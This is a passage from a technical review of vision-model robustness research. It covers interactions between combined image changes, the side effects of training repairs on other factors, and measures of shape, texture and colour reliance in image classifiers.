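The measured rate is only 3.3 points higher. That difference would be uncertain by about 4 points if all the tests were independent, and the uncertainty is probably larger because ten edits of the same image are not independent. The measured rate is also lower than the sum of the two separate rates, 55.8%. The result is therefore roughly what we would expect without any interaction. For another pair, the light in the sky and the buildings, 40.8% of tests failed, but the paper does not give the separate rates.

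In tests of a different rule, two changes partly offset each other. The rule forbids the car to accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres in the same lane. Making that vehicle green caused failures in 39.7% of tests, and turning it into a truck caused failures in 10.5%. A green truck caused failures in 25.5%. The change to a truck therefore caused failures when the vehicle kept its original colour but seemed to prevent some when the vehicle was green.

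A truck may be easier to notice because it fills more of the picture, which could make up for a confusing colour. The image generator may also have drawn trucks in a different shade of green. Mozumder and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations. Researchers have less control over such details when they edit an image than when they render one.

The network broke the rule about steering left in 90.3% of tests when the generator could change the whole background, compared with 51.3% when it could change only lighting and poles together. Testing background features individually would have greatly underestimated this failure rate. However, the larger edit may also have changed each feature more strongly, so the extra failures need not come from an interaction between features. The effect also depended on the rule, as changing the whole background caused no failures for four of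 the seven driving rules.

Some edits may have made the rule inapplicable, for example by removing the lane markings that show which lane the car is in. To check, Mozumder and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise whether an edited image still met a rule's conditions. About 91% of the edited driving images did, so inapplicable rules could account for only a small part of the 90% failure rate.

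### Traffic signs and the worst combination

The clearest result for classification comes from the traffic-sign tests of Berghoff and colleagues. Shifting and rescaling together left 85.5% of images robust, which is lower than the 88.1% expected if the two effects were independent and the 87.7% expected if their losses simply added. With 12,630 test images, a difference of more than 2 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

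This may be because the two changes affect the same part of the picture. Enlarging a sign brings its edge closer to the image border, so a shift that was harmless before may cut off part of the sign.

Berghoff and colleagues also tested many other pairs, such as brightness with rotation, and found that combining changes lowered robustness in most cases. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because an image counts as robust only if it passes every change tried, and the combined test includes all the images from both separate tests, at least when each range includes the option of no change. If the search is complete, the combined score therefore cannot exceed the lower of the two separate scores.

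The combined test also has many more chances to find an error. If a tester tries ten shifts and ten sizes, including the original position and size, the separate tests cover 19 versions of each sign and the combined test covers 100. The result for shifting and rescaling therefore does not show that average accuracy under combined changes is lower than the separate losses would predict.

### When the training data have several flaws

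The studies so far mostly measure what happens when test images change in several ways. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines differences between training and test data, which can also arise from unbalanced training data. It compares 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, drawn from eight datasets, and evaluates more than 100,000 models. The methods include standard networks, ways of altering training images, and multimodal models such as GPT-4o.

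In five of the datasets, the researchers controlled how the training and test sets differed by choosing which images went into the training set. The test set contained every combination of properties equally often. One of these datasets, dSprites, contains simple drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts in different colours and sizes, and the model has to name the shape.

The training set could have three kinds of flaw. It could contain a spurious correlation, for example if all the squares were red, all the ellipses yellow and all the hearts blue. Some values of a property could be rare, such as red for the shapes, or missing, such as purple for the backgrounds. Jeon and colleagues combined these flaws by applying them to different properties. For example, a training set might link the colour of the shape to its name and also leave out purple backgrounds.

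Two or three flaws together usually lowered performance more than one flaw did. But when one flaw was much more harmful than the others, adding the others made little difference.

A floor on accuracy could produce this pattern. In the example with coloured shapes, a network could learn to name shapes by their colour alone. On the balanced test set, where each shape is equally likely to have any of the three colours, it would be right a third of the time, no better than guessing. Leaving purple backgrounds out of the training set could hardly lower its score further. Unfamiliar backgrounds might still considerably reduce the accuracy of a network that had learned to use shape, so the small extra loss would not show that they are harmless.

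The same study offers some support for simpler tests. Methods that helped with one kind of flaw tended to help with the others, even when they were designed for only one. If that holds generally, a test with a single flaw could often identify a better method, even if it could not predict that method's accuracy under several flaws. Standard random alterations of the training images did best overall.

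These results do not directly provide the four accuracies needed to measure an interaction between viewpoint and lighting. Those accuracies show how one network responds to different test images, but changing the training set produces a different network. A flaw in the training data may also affect accuracy on images that look ordinary.

### Comparing the combined results

The table gives losses in percentage points and classifies each result by comparing the measured loss with the sum of the losses from each change alone. It also gives the loss expected if the two changes acted independently. This second figure is often the better comparison when losses are large, because an image that already fails under one change cannot fail again under the other. The pairs are not a representative sample, since researchers tend to describe the combinations with the most striking results.

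| Combined changes | Study | Sum of separate losses | Loss if independent | Measured loss | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting and rescaling traffic signs | Berghoff and colleagues | 12.3 | 11.9 | 14.5 | More than additive, counting the worst combination |
| Lighting and traffic-light poles, steering | Mozumder and colleagues | 55.8 | 48.0 | 51.3 | About additive |
| Green colour and truck, acceleration | Mozumder and colleagues | 50.2 | 46.0 | 25.5 | Less than additive |
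| City and night, driving with BLIP-2 | Mallak and Maalouf | 47.3 | 44.2 | 15.2 | Less than additive |
| City and night, average over driving networks | Mallak and Maalouf | 62.2 | 52.5 | 28.6 | Less than additive |
| Spring to summer and night, driving | Mallak and Maalouf | Not reported | Not reported | 81.0 | Cannot be classed |
| Several flaws in the training data | Jeon and colleagues | Varies | Varies | Usually larger than for one flaw | Less than additive where one flaw dominates |
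| Two kinds of damage to photographs | Dai and Berleant | Not reported | Not reported | Only averages over all test sets | Cannot be classed |
| Two or five scene factors, classification | Ibrahim and colleagues | 101.9 for all five | 66.6 for all five | Not reported | Cannot be classed |

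## Does training on one factor help or harm robustness to the others?

A developer who finds a weakness in a classifier will usually try to fix it with more training, which can also change how well the classifier handles other factors. For example, further training on varied backgrounds might raise accuracy on new backgrounds from 60% to 80% but lower accuracy under new lighting from 85% to 70%. A test of backgrounds alone would miss that loss and overstate the benefit of the training, or understate it if the training had also improved accuracy under new lighting.

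Training on one factor can help or harm robustness to others. Jeon and colleagues found that methods that help with one kind of flaw in the training data tend to help with others. But *ImageNet-X* reports that randomly altering the colours of training images improved robustness to changes in colour and brightness but reduced robustness to changes in pose. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) found no method that consistently improved robustness, so it recommends studying several kinds of change at once.

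### When only some objects vary

Ibrahim and colleagues tested how training on one factor affects robustness to others, using their rendered dataset of 50 objects in each of 54 classes. They varied one factor, such as position, in a chosen share of the training objects and showed the rest only at baseline values. The share refers to objects rather than images, so 5% means that two or three objects per class varied. They then tested the networks on new objects.

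The table gives the average accuracy of their 11 fine-tuned networks on new objects when the factor changes, in per cent.

| Factor | No training objects vary | 5% vary | 95% vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 32.7 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Background | 60.6 | 48.8 | 79.7 |
| Size | 62.5 | 43.5 | 75.9 |
| Position | 76.4 | 45.3 | 79.7 |
| Light colour | 79.5 | 48.4 | 80.4 |

For every factor except pose, training with a little variation was worse than training with none. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the gaps for position and light colour grew from only a few points to nearly 40. The gaps average 41 to 43 points with fine-tuning and about 36 with linear evaluation.

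They attribute this to overfitting, which the make-up of the training set could explain. If training used all 101 images of each varying object, two or three objects supplied over four fifths of the images in their class, so a network could do well by memorising them. The imbalance would be milder with only 25 backgrounds, and accuracy did fall less for background than for size, position or light colour.

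With 95% of the objects varying, the gaps almost disappeared, but part of the improvement came from a lower baseline. For light colour, the gap went from −3 points to +3, mostly because baseline accuracy fell from 82.7% to 77.3%. Accuracy under changed light rose by less than a point. Robustness to pose did improve, since accuracy on turned objects more than doubled.

In a separate experiment, every training object differed from the baseline in a set percentage of its images. All five gaps shrank as this percentage grew, but the gaps for pose and size were still large at 50%.

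### Effects on the other factors

Overall, the side effects in the study were slightly beneficial. When half of the objects varied in one factor, the gaps for the other factors shrank by an average of 1 to 3 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues also write that training on one factor improved robustness to others by as much as 41% with linear evaluation and 48% with fine-tuning. These figures are the slopes of fitted lines, not points gained over ordinary training. A slope of 0.48 means the gap shrank by about half a point for each additional 1% of objects that varied.

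The 48% is the slope for light colour when size varied in training. Between shares of 5% and 95%, that slope means the gap shrank by about 43 points. The original gap for light colour was only 3 points, so it must have grown first. Training on a few objects of varying size therefore seems to have damaged robustness to light colour too, and adding more such objects mostly undid the damage.

Robustness to pose improved least when other factors varied in training. With fine-tuning, the slopes for pose were only 53% to 61% as steep as those for the factor that varied. But when all five factors varied together, robustness to pose improved most, and robustness to light colour did not improve.

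Ibrahim and colleagues' results do not support their inference that noticeable gains for pose require several factors to vary at once. The combined training also varied pose, and varying pose alone raised accuracy from 32.7% to 68.7%. Pose also had the most room to improve, with a gap of 50 points compared with 3 for light colour. Testing whether the other four factors add anything would require comparing training on pose alone with training on all five, using the same number of images.

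### When only some classes vary

In their last training experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 27 of the 54 classes at random and varied one factor for half of the objects in those classes. The other classes appeared only at baseline values. With fine-tuning, the gap averaged 50 points across the five factors. It was 60 points for pose and 46 to 50 for the others.

They compare this with the average gap of 20 points for networks that saw no variation, and conclude that variation in some classes more than doubled the loss. But the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 20 points are the difference between baseline and changed images, while the captions describe the 50 points as a difference between classes that varied in training and classes that did not.

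On either reading, the training did harm for at least four factors. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a 50-point gap for light colour means that the networks correctly classified at most about half of the changed images in the other classes, compared with 79.5% for networks trained without variation. The same reasoning applies to position, size and background, but not to pose, where networks trained without variation were only 32.7% accurate.

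A spurious correlation could explain the harm. In training, light of an unusual colour appeared only with 27 of the classes, so a network could learn to rule out the other 27 whenever the light looked unusual. This would also explain why light colour, which had hardly affected performance before, now reduced it about as much as background did.

Classes very similar to one that had varied during training did better. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured similarity by the meanings of the class names, and things with related names may not look alike.

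### Which combinations a network has to see

If a link between class and factor causes the harm, training on more combinations of the two should reduce it. Madan, Henry and colleagues tested this for viewpoint with convolutional networks in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020; final version 2022).

One of Madan and colleagues' datasets has photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six classes and from six directions, which gives a grid of 36 combinations. They withheld one combination from each row and column, so the training images included every class and every direction but not, for example, a bus from the side. They trained networks on increasing shares of the remaining combinations, always with 70,000 images in total, so more combinations meant fewer images of each.

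The networks had to name both the class and the direction. Their score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies:

$$\text{score}=\sqrt{A_{\text{class}}\times A_{\text{direction}}}$$

A network that is 90% accurate on class and 40% accurate on direction gets a score of 60%. A higher score therefore does not guarantee that the network names objects better, and in these experiments the two accuracies did not always rise together.

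As the networks trained on more combinations, their scores rose substantially on the combinations withheld from training but fell somewhat on new images of the combinations they had seen. A developer who tested only the combinations seen in training would have concluded that the more varied training set was worse. The pattern was the same for rendered cars and for handwritten digits at different positions and sizes.

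Madan and colleagues tested whether a larger set of combinations helps only because it includes views closer to the withheld ones. They started with the closest directions and added increasingly distant ones, and scores on the withheld combinations still rose.

The result fits the half-class experiment. If a network sees each class from only one direction, it can use the direction to predict the class. Each additional combination of class and direction weakens that correlation.

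### Units that respond to class but not to viewpoint

Madan and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside the networks. Each unit in a layer outputs a number, called its activation, for every image. They averaged each unit's activation over the images of each combination and rescaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1.

Let $\hat a$ be a unit's average for the class it responds to most, and $\bar a$ its average for the other classes. Let $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ be its highest and lowest values for its preferred class across the directions. Then

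$$S=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},\qquad I=1-(a_{\max}-a_{\min}),\qquad \Gamma=\sqrt{S\,I}$$

$S$ measures selectivity for class, $I$ measures invariance to viewpoint, and $\Gamma$ combines them into a specialisation score. A unit that responds only to the front of a bus has perfect selectivity but no invariance, so its $\Gamma$ is 0. Another unit's response might average 0.8 for buses and 0.2 for everything else, and vary only between 0.7 and 0.9 as the bus turns. Its selectivity is 0.6, its invariance is 0.8 and its $\Gamma$ is about 0.69. This unit would probably still respond to a bus seen from a direction withheld from training. Units that identify the direction instead need selectivity for viewpoint and invariance to class.

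Specialisation and scores on withheld combinations both rose as the networks were trained on more combinations. Specialisation was also higher when Madan and colleagues trained separate networks for class and direction than when they trained one network that shared all but its last layers between the two tasks. The separate networks did much better on withheld combinations, although the shared network did equally well or slightly better on familiar ones. Separate networks with an eighth as many units still beat a very wide shared one, so size does not explain the difference.

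A shared network has to keep information about both class and direction, which may prevent its units from specialising. The evidence for this is only correlational, because the networks that specialised more also differed in their training data or design. All these networks were trained from scratch, so the advantage of separate networks may not hold for pretrained encoders.

### An audit based on analysis of variance

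Checking every factor after each repair takes a lot of testing. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes an audit that uses one set of generated images for all of them. The tester records the model's loss on each image, then groups the images by the values of one factor, such as three camera angles. Analysis of variance compares the differences between the groups with the variation inside them:

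$$F=\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance within groups}}$$

The tester adjusts both variances for the number of groups and images. If camera angle has no effect on the loss, $F$ should be close to 1. They then regroup the same images by another factor and repeat the calculation.

Sarkar trained a small network to mark out the objects in 500 generated scenes. The scenes varied only in the objects' material, and all had a plain background, the same light and the same camera angle. In an audit on 400 scenes with more variation, background complexity had the highest $F$.

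To correct this, Sarkar trained the network further on 100 new scenes and 200 pairs of scenes that differed in a single factor. A penalty pushed the network to give both scenes in a pair the same features. The table shows $F$ before and after this training. The last two columns give each factor's share of the total variance in the loss, calculated from $F$ and the numbers of groups and scenes.

| Factor | $F$ before | $F$ after | Share before (%) | Share after (%) |
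|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 | 31 | 5 |
| Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 | 5 | 33 |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 | 1 | 40 |

Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the network came to depend on other factors instead of the background. But $F$ is a ratio, so it can also rise because the other variation has shrunk. The network's overlap score, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.948 to 0.998, so its errors had almost disappeared. If the total variance in the loss fell from 100 units to 1, the part due to camera angle would have fallen from about 1.1 units to 0.4, even though $F$ rose sixtyfold.

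The audit therefore shows that camera angle explained much more of the remaining variation, but not that changing the angle did more harm than before. Comparing the average loss at each angle before and after the repair would show whether it did.

Sarkar reports no repeated training runs, and nobody appears to have replicated the result independently. The closest thing to a replication is another experiment in the same paper, which used simple drawings of shapes. After a repair aimed at position and orientation, $F$ for shape size rose from 5.8 to 26.3, but size still accounted for under 3% of the variance.

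The problem may also come from the penalty rather than the extra images. In both experiments, networks trained on the targeted images did better without the penalty. On the shapes, their accuracy was 79.0% without it and 75.1% with it.

The audit groups images by one factor at a time, so it also cannot detect interactions between factors. Sarkar suggests that eight conditions could be enough for five factors with two values each, but a fractional design this small mixes the effects of single factors with interactions between pairs. The experiments avoided this problem by using hundreds or thousands of varied images.

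### How a repair can expose another weakness

Evidence of harmful side effects is stronger for training that removes one of several spurious correlations. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a network's reliance on one misleading cue could increase its reliance on others, both on ImageNet and on a set of car images.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) measured the effect using photographs of two groups of birds, pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Some of the pictures also had a watermark. In training, the background matched the bird's group in 95% of pictures and the watermark matched it in 90%, so a network could use either to predict the group.

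Training with random backgrounds removed the correlation between background and class, but it lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Training with random watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. These figures are averages over five training runs, and the losses were consistent across runs.

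Alavi's explanation is that a correct background had been helping to offset a misleading watermark. Suppose the bird adds 3 to the margin of the correct class, and the background and watermark each add 2 when correct and subtract 2 when misleading. With a correct background and a misleading watermark, the margin is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. Once the network ignores the background, the margin falls to 3 − 2 = 1. A small disturbance is then more likely to cause an error, even if the network relies on the watermark no more than before.

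The same repair helps when both cues mislead, because the margin rises from 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 to 1. In Alavi's experiment, accuracy on the worst group of pictures rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, and to 98.2% when the watermarks were random too. A developer who looked only at pictures with a misleading watermark would have rejected a repair that greatly improved accuracy on the worst group.

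One-factor tests can also miss a weakness when several cues are redundant. Alavi added eight artificial cues to photographs of cats and dogs. Changing one cue rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still supported the original answer. In three of five runs, a test that changed one cue at a time and counted changed answers detected none of the cues. Measuring how far each change moved the margin revealed all eight.

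### What to retest after a repair

Whether a repair helps or harms robustness to other factors depends on what the training set links together. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the small benefits appeared when half of the objects varied, and the large losses appeared when variation was limited to a few objects or to some of the classes. The losses in Alavi's study occurred because the repair removed a cue that had been offsetting another. These studies give no general rule for predicting the effect, so a developer has to measure it for each repair.

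The evaluator should repeat the baseline test and the test of the repaired factor, and report both accuracies. They should also retest the other factors, even those that caused little trouble before. Light colour reduced the accuracy of Ibrahim and colleagues' networks by only 3 points until partial variation in training made it a serious weakness.

Combined tests should pair the factor the model was trained on with each of the others, because that training may have removed something that compensated for the others. If the classifier's scores are available, changes in the margin can reveal a loss of robustness before it causes errors.

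The evaluator should report results for classes and objects that varied in the repair data separately from results for those that did not. A single average could hide a loss in half of the classes behind a gain in the other half. The evaluator should also train the repaired model several times, since a difference between two single runs may be due to chance.

Finally, a model trained on renderings to make it more robust also needs to be tested on photographs, because VIAT, which trains on worst-case views, helped far less on photographs than on renderings. Taori and colleagues similarly found, across 204 models and 213 test conditions, that robustness to artificial changes such as added noise often carried over little or not at all to natural differences between sets of photographs.

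## How do models use shape, texture and colour when these agree or conflict?

Turning an object changes several cues at once, so a test that varies only pose can't show which cues a model uses. To find out, researchers make the cues conflict, remove them one at a time, or train networks on only some of them.

### The cue-conflict test

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so it can't reveal which cue a model uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) therefore made images whose shape and texture belong to different classes.

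They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per class. A texture picture might show elephant skin or, for a manufactured object, many bottles packed together. They kept only pictures that all four networks in their study classified correctly.

They then combined the pictures with style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of an image until it matches one picture in content and another in style, as measured by a neural network's features. Content is the pattern of features at each position. Style is a set of statistics that ignore position. If $F_i(x)$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $x$, the style of an image consists of the sums

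$$G_{ij}=\sum_x F_i(x)\,F_j(x)$$

for all pairs of features. Each sum measures how strongly two features occur together, but not where, so it preserves the wrinkles of elephant skin and discards the elephant's outline. Combining a cat with elephant skin gives a cat-shaped figure covered in wrinkles. ResNet-50's top answer for one such image was "Indian elephant", although it had correctly called the original photograph a tabby cat.

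Ten people saw all 1,280 combined images, each for a fraction of a second, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not favour shape or texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues translated ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

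People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the test is still used. *The Shape of Events* (2026) applies the 16-class version to nine differently trained copies of one network.

The training data strongly influenced the bias. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more robust to noise and changes in contrast, though not to blur. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones raised that accuracy to 76.7%, although the extra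 training may account for the small gain over the standard network.

### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose a model classifies 100 cue-conflict images and answers with the shape 10 times, the texture 10 times and something else 80 times. A second model answers with the shape 50 times and the texture 50 times. Both have a shape bias of 50%, but the first fails to recognise either cue in most images.

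Shape bias can also rise when a model gets worse at recognising shape. If a model's shape answers fall from 40 to 30 and its texture answers fall from 40 to 10, its shape bias rises from 50% to 75%. A higher score could therefore mean that training improved the use of shape or that it damaged the use of texture.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and another about the list of permitted answers. If a network scores rabbit highest, then cat, then dog, but rabbit is not on the list, the test records "cat". That answer then counts as use of a cue that did not determine the network's real answer.

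Restricting the list of classes can greatly change the measured shape bias. Averaged over the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, answers matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time when every class was available. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Dividing the average for shape by the sum of the two averages gives a shape bias of about 16% with every class and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images. An advantage of the restricted list is that it makes the networks' test more like the one given to people, who also had to choose from 16 classes.

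### Are the two cues equally easy to see?

A fair test of preference needs two cues that are about equally clear. Style transfer doesn't guarantee this. Kim and colleagues show an unrecognisable keyboard covered in elephant skin, and a bear that can't be made out under a texture of clocks. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of their own images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

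Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues. Agreement between people was low for the textures (0.29) and higher for the shapes (0.73), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So people in the original experiment may have favoured shape partly because many of the textures were unclear to them.

The cues also overlap. For example, a texture made of many small bottles still contains bottle shapes. Kim and colleagues found that the networks' success at recognising the "shape" in cue-conflict images correlated with their success on edge drawings, but only weakly with their success on silhouettes. The test therefore seems to measure the use of local contours more than overall form.

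Style transfer also applies the texture to the background. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded out the background texture, leaving it only on the object, and every model's shape bias rose. With a blank background, a standard ResNet-50 still favoured shape only slightly, while a version trained without labels reached nearly 100%. The scoring method also affected the measured bias. Comparing each image with one shape match and one texture match gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 2% on the original images, compared with the roughly 20% that Geirhos and colleagues had found.

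### A replacement with separate cues

Kim and colleagues propose a new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, which shows the cues in separate images. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as clock and hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking of classes. If the correct class has rank $r_i$ on image $i$, then sensitivity to a cue is

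$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

over the $N$ images that show it. An image contributes 1 if the correct class comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. Kim and colleagues still calculate a ratio, shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, but they also report each sensitivity separately. The two models in the earlier example would no longer look the same.

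The images are much easier to recognise. With all classes available, the convolutional networks averaged 46% on shape and 63% on texture. Agreement between people was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

Several comparisons between models come out differently on REFINED-BIAS than on cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues tested 32 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. On cue-conflict images, adversarial training increased the preference for shape more than methods designed to do so. On REFINED-BIAS, adversarial training had no significant effect on preference and did not increase sensitivity to either cue, while training on images made by mixing or masking photographs increased sensitivity to both. The standard ResNet-50 clearly preferred texture on cue-conflict images (77%) but showed almost no preference on REFINED-BIAS (49%).

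REFINED-BIAS also changed the comparisons between designs. Swin and CMT, two transformers that combine local details in stages, were more sensitive to shape than the plain transformer ViT. On the cue-conflict test, CMT's shape preference had differed little from ViT's, and Swin's had been lower. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' parameters with less and less precision, the networks became less accurate, yet their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose. On REFINED-BIAS, their sensitivity to both cues fell, which is easier to reconcile with the loss of accuracy.

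These results are a good reason not to compare models by the old ratio alone, but the evidence that the new ranking is correct is weaker. Kim and colleagues judge each benchmark partly by whether its results match the effects they expect from each training method. For example, they expect adversarial training to leave the preference unchanged, while other researchers have concluded that it makes networks rely more on shape. Two of the training methods also had only three networks each, so the lack of a significant effect on cue-conflict images is weak evidence about those methods.

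The ratio has a different meaning in REFINED-BIAS, since shape and texture never conflict in the same image. It compares how well a network recognises clocks by shape with how well it recognises strawberries by texture. It doesn't show which cue the network would follow if a clock had the surface of a strawberry.

### Preference and reliance

Even a perfect cue-conflict test would not measure how much a model needs each cue in ordinary images. Suppose that in a photograph of a cat, its shape adds 3 to the score for "cat" and its fur adds 4, while every other class scores 1. The model correctly answers "cat", with a score of 7, and would still be right with the shape alone. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "cat" scores 3 and "elephant" scores at least 4, so the model answers "elephant". A model that behaved like this on every image would have a shape bias of 0%.

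If we remove the fur without adding another texture, the score for "cat" is 3, which is still the highest, so the answer remains correct. The model follows texture when the cues conflict, but it can do without texture when the shape is clear. A model's preference is the cue it follows in a conflict, while its reliance on a cue is how much accuracy it loses when that cue is missing.

### Splitting an image into its cues

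One way to measure how much a model relies on shape or texture is to make two versions of each photograph, one that keeps mainly the shape and one that keeps mainly the texture. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) make these images without a neural network.

For the shape version, they let colour spread between neighbouring pixels, as ink spreads through wet paper. It spreads freely along an edge but only weakly across it. If $|\nabla u|$ is the steepness of the change in colour, the strength of the spread across an edge is

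$$g=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+|\nabla u|^2/\kappa^2}}$$

With their setting of $\kappa=1/15$, a steepness of 0.02 leaves 96% of the spread, so faint patterns soon blur away, while a steepness of 0.5 leaves only 13%, so strong outlines survive. A zebra's stripes are also strong edges, so they would probably survive too.

For the texture version, they divide the picture into 32 irregular cells and fill each with a piece cut from a random place in the same photograph. This breaks up the outline, but a typical cell is almost a fifth as wide as the picture, so it can contain a whole ear or wheel. The networks averaged about 85% accuracy on these images, and some of that may come from recognising parts rather than texture.

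Heinert and colleagues tested 43 classifiers on 16 ImageNet classes. Let $Q_S$, $Q_T$ and $Q_O$ be a model's accuracy on the shape, texture and original images, and let $s$ and $t$ be the averages of $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ over all the models. Their two measures are

$$S_{\text{cd}}=\frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s+Q_T/t}\qquad\qquad R_{\text{cd}}=\frac{Q_S+Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

$S_{\text{cd}}$ measures shape bias, and $R_{\text{cd}}$ measures how much accuracy remains, on average, when a cue is weakened. The table gives results in per cent for some of the models.

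| Model | Shape images | Texture images | $S_{\text{cd}}$ | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 22.8 | 77.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 32.6 | 84.8 | 36.3 | 18.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.9 | 93.1 | 52.8 | 45.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.8 | 96.9 | 56.3 | 34.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 79.9 | 75.8 | 61.1 | 56.4 |

The two measures of shape bias rank the 43 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.905, but they can give the same model different labels. ConvNeXt-L, a recent convolutional network, is shape-biased by one measure and texture-biased by the other, and it is more accurate on the texture images. Dividing by the averages causes this difference, because an $S_{\text{cd}}$ above 50% means that a model favours shape more than the average model in the comparison. Adding other models to the comparison could therefore change its label.

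$R_{\text{cd}}$ predicted how well the classifiers withstood noise, blur and similar damage, with a rank correlation of 0.951, compared with 0.793 for cue-conflict shape bias. This is partly to be expected, because $R_{\text{cd}}$ is itself the accuracy that remains after two kinds of damage. Heinert and colleagues also chose the irregular cells after trying several ways of removing shape, apparently on the same models. With square pieces instead, the rank correlation between the two kinds of shape bias was only 0.27, and with diamonds it was −0.30. The high correlations may therefore be partly due to the choice of method. For 23 networks that label every pixel of an image, $R_{\text{cd}}$ predicted robustness much less well, with correlations below 0.5 when the irregular cells were used.

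### Removing equal amounts of information

Researchers can also suppress one cue at a time and compare how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this for shape, texture and colour in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, although newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

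But a larger loss after removing shape could mean either that the network relies more on shape or that the method of removing shape destroyed more information about the class. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to rule out the second explanation by comparing changes that do equal damage.

They took 800 photographs in 16 classes and described each by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at several scales. They then looked for the combinations of these measurements that best separate the classes. In the resulting space, let $S_B$ be the spread between the class averages and $S_W$ the spread of images around their own class average. Separability is $J=S_B/S_W$, and the damage done by a change is

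$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If blurring lowers $J$ from 4 to 3, the index is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred the photographs to suppress texture and warped them on a grid to suppress shape, each at many strengths, and compared a network's accuracy under blur and warping at similar values of the index.

All five convolutional networks kept less of their accuracy under blur than under warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found. Five transformers generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks under both changes.

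The new result may not be due to the matching, because Jiang and colleagues also changed how they removed shape. They warped the picture, which leaves the object in one piece, instead of shuffling pieces of the picture as the earlier method did. In a pilot test without matching, four of the five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. Together, the five kept 68.3% of their accuracy under blur, 72.3% under warping and 91.5% in greyscale.

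Blur also damages shape. In the pilot test, it reduced one measure of shape to 57% of its original value, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from contours. They also used up to 512 combined measurements to separate only 800 photographs, and calculated the original separability on those same photographs, so some of that separation must be specific to them. Their index may therefore change whenever the measurements do, even if no information about the class is lost. Matching the damage is a sound idea, but whether convolutional networks rely more on shape or on texture remains unsettled.

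### Networks trained on some of the cues

The tests above measure which cues trained networks use. *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues, 2024) examines what a network can learn from training images that contain only some of the cues. The task was to label every pixel of a scene as road, car, person and so on.

They trained a separate network from scratch on each version of the images. To isolate colour, they gave the network one pixel at a time. To isolate texture, they filled irregular cells with patches of road, sky or other classes, which removed the layout of the scene. To isolate shape, they either smoothed the surfaces but kept the colours, as Heinert and colleagues did, or reduced the scene to a drawing of its contours. Texture can't appear without some brightness or colour, so no network could learn from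 shape and texture alone.

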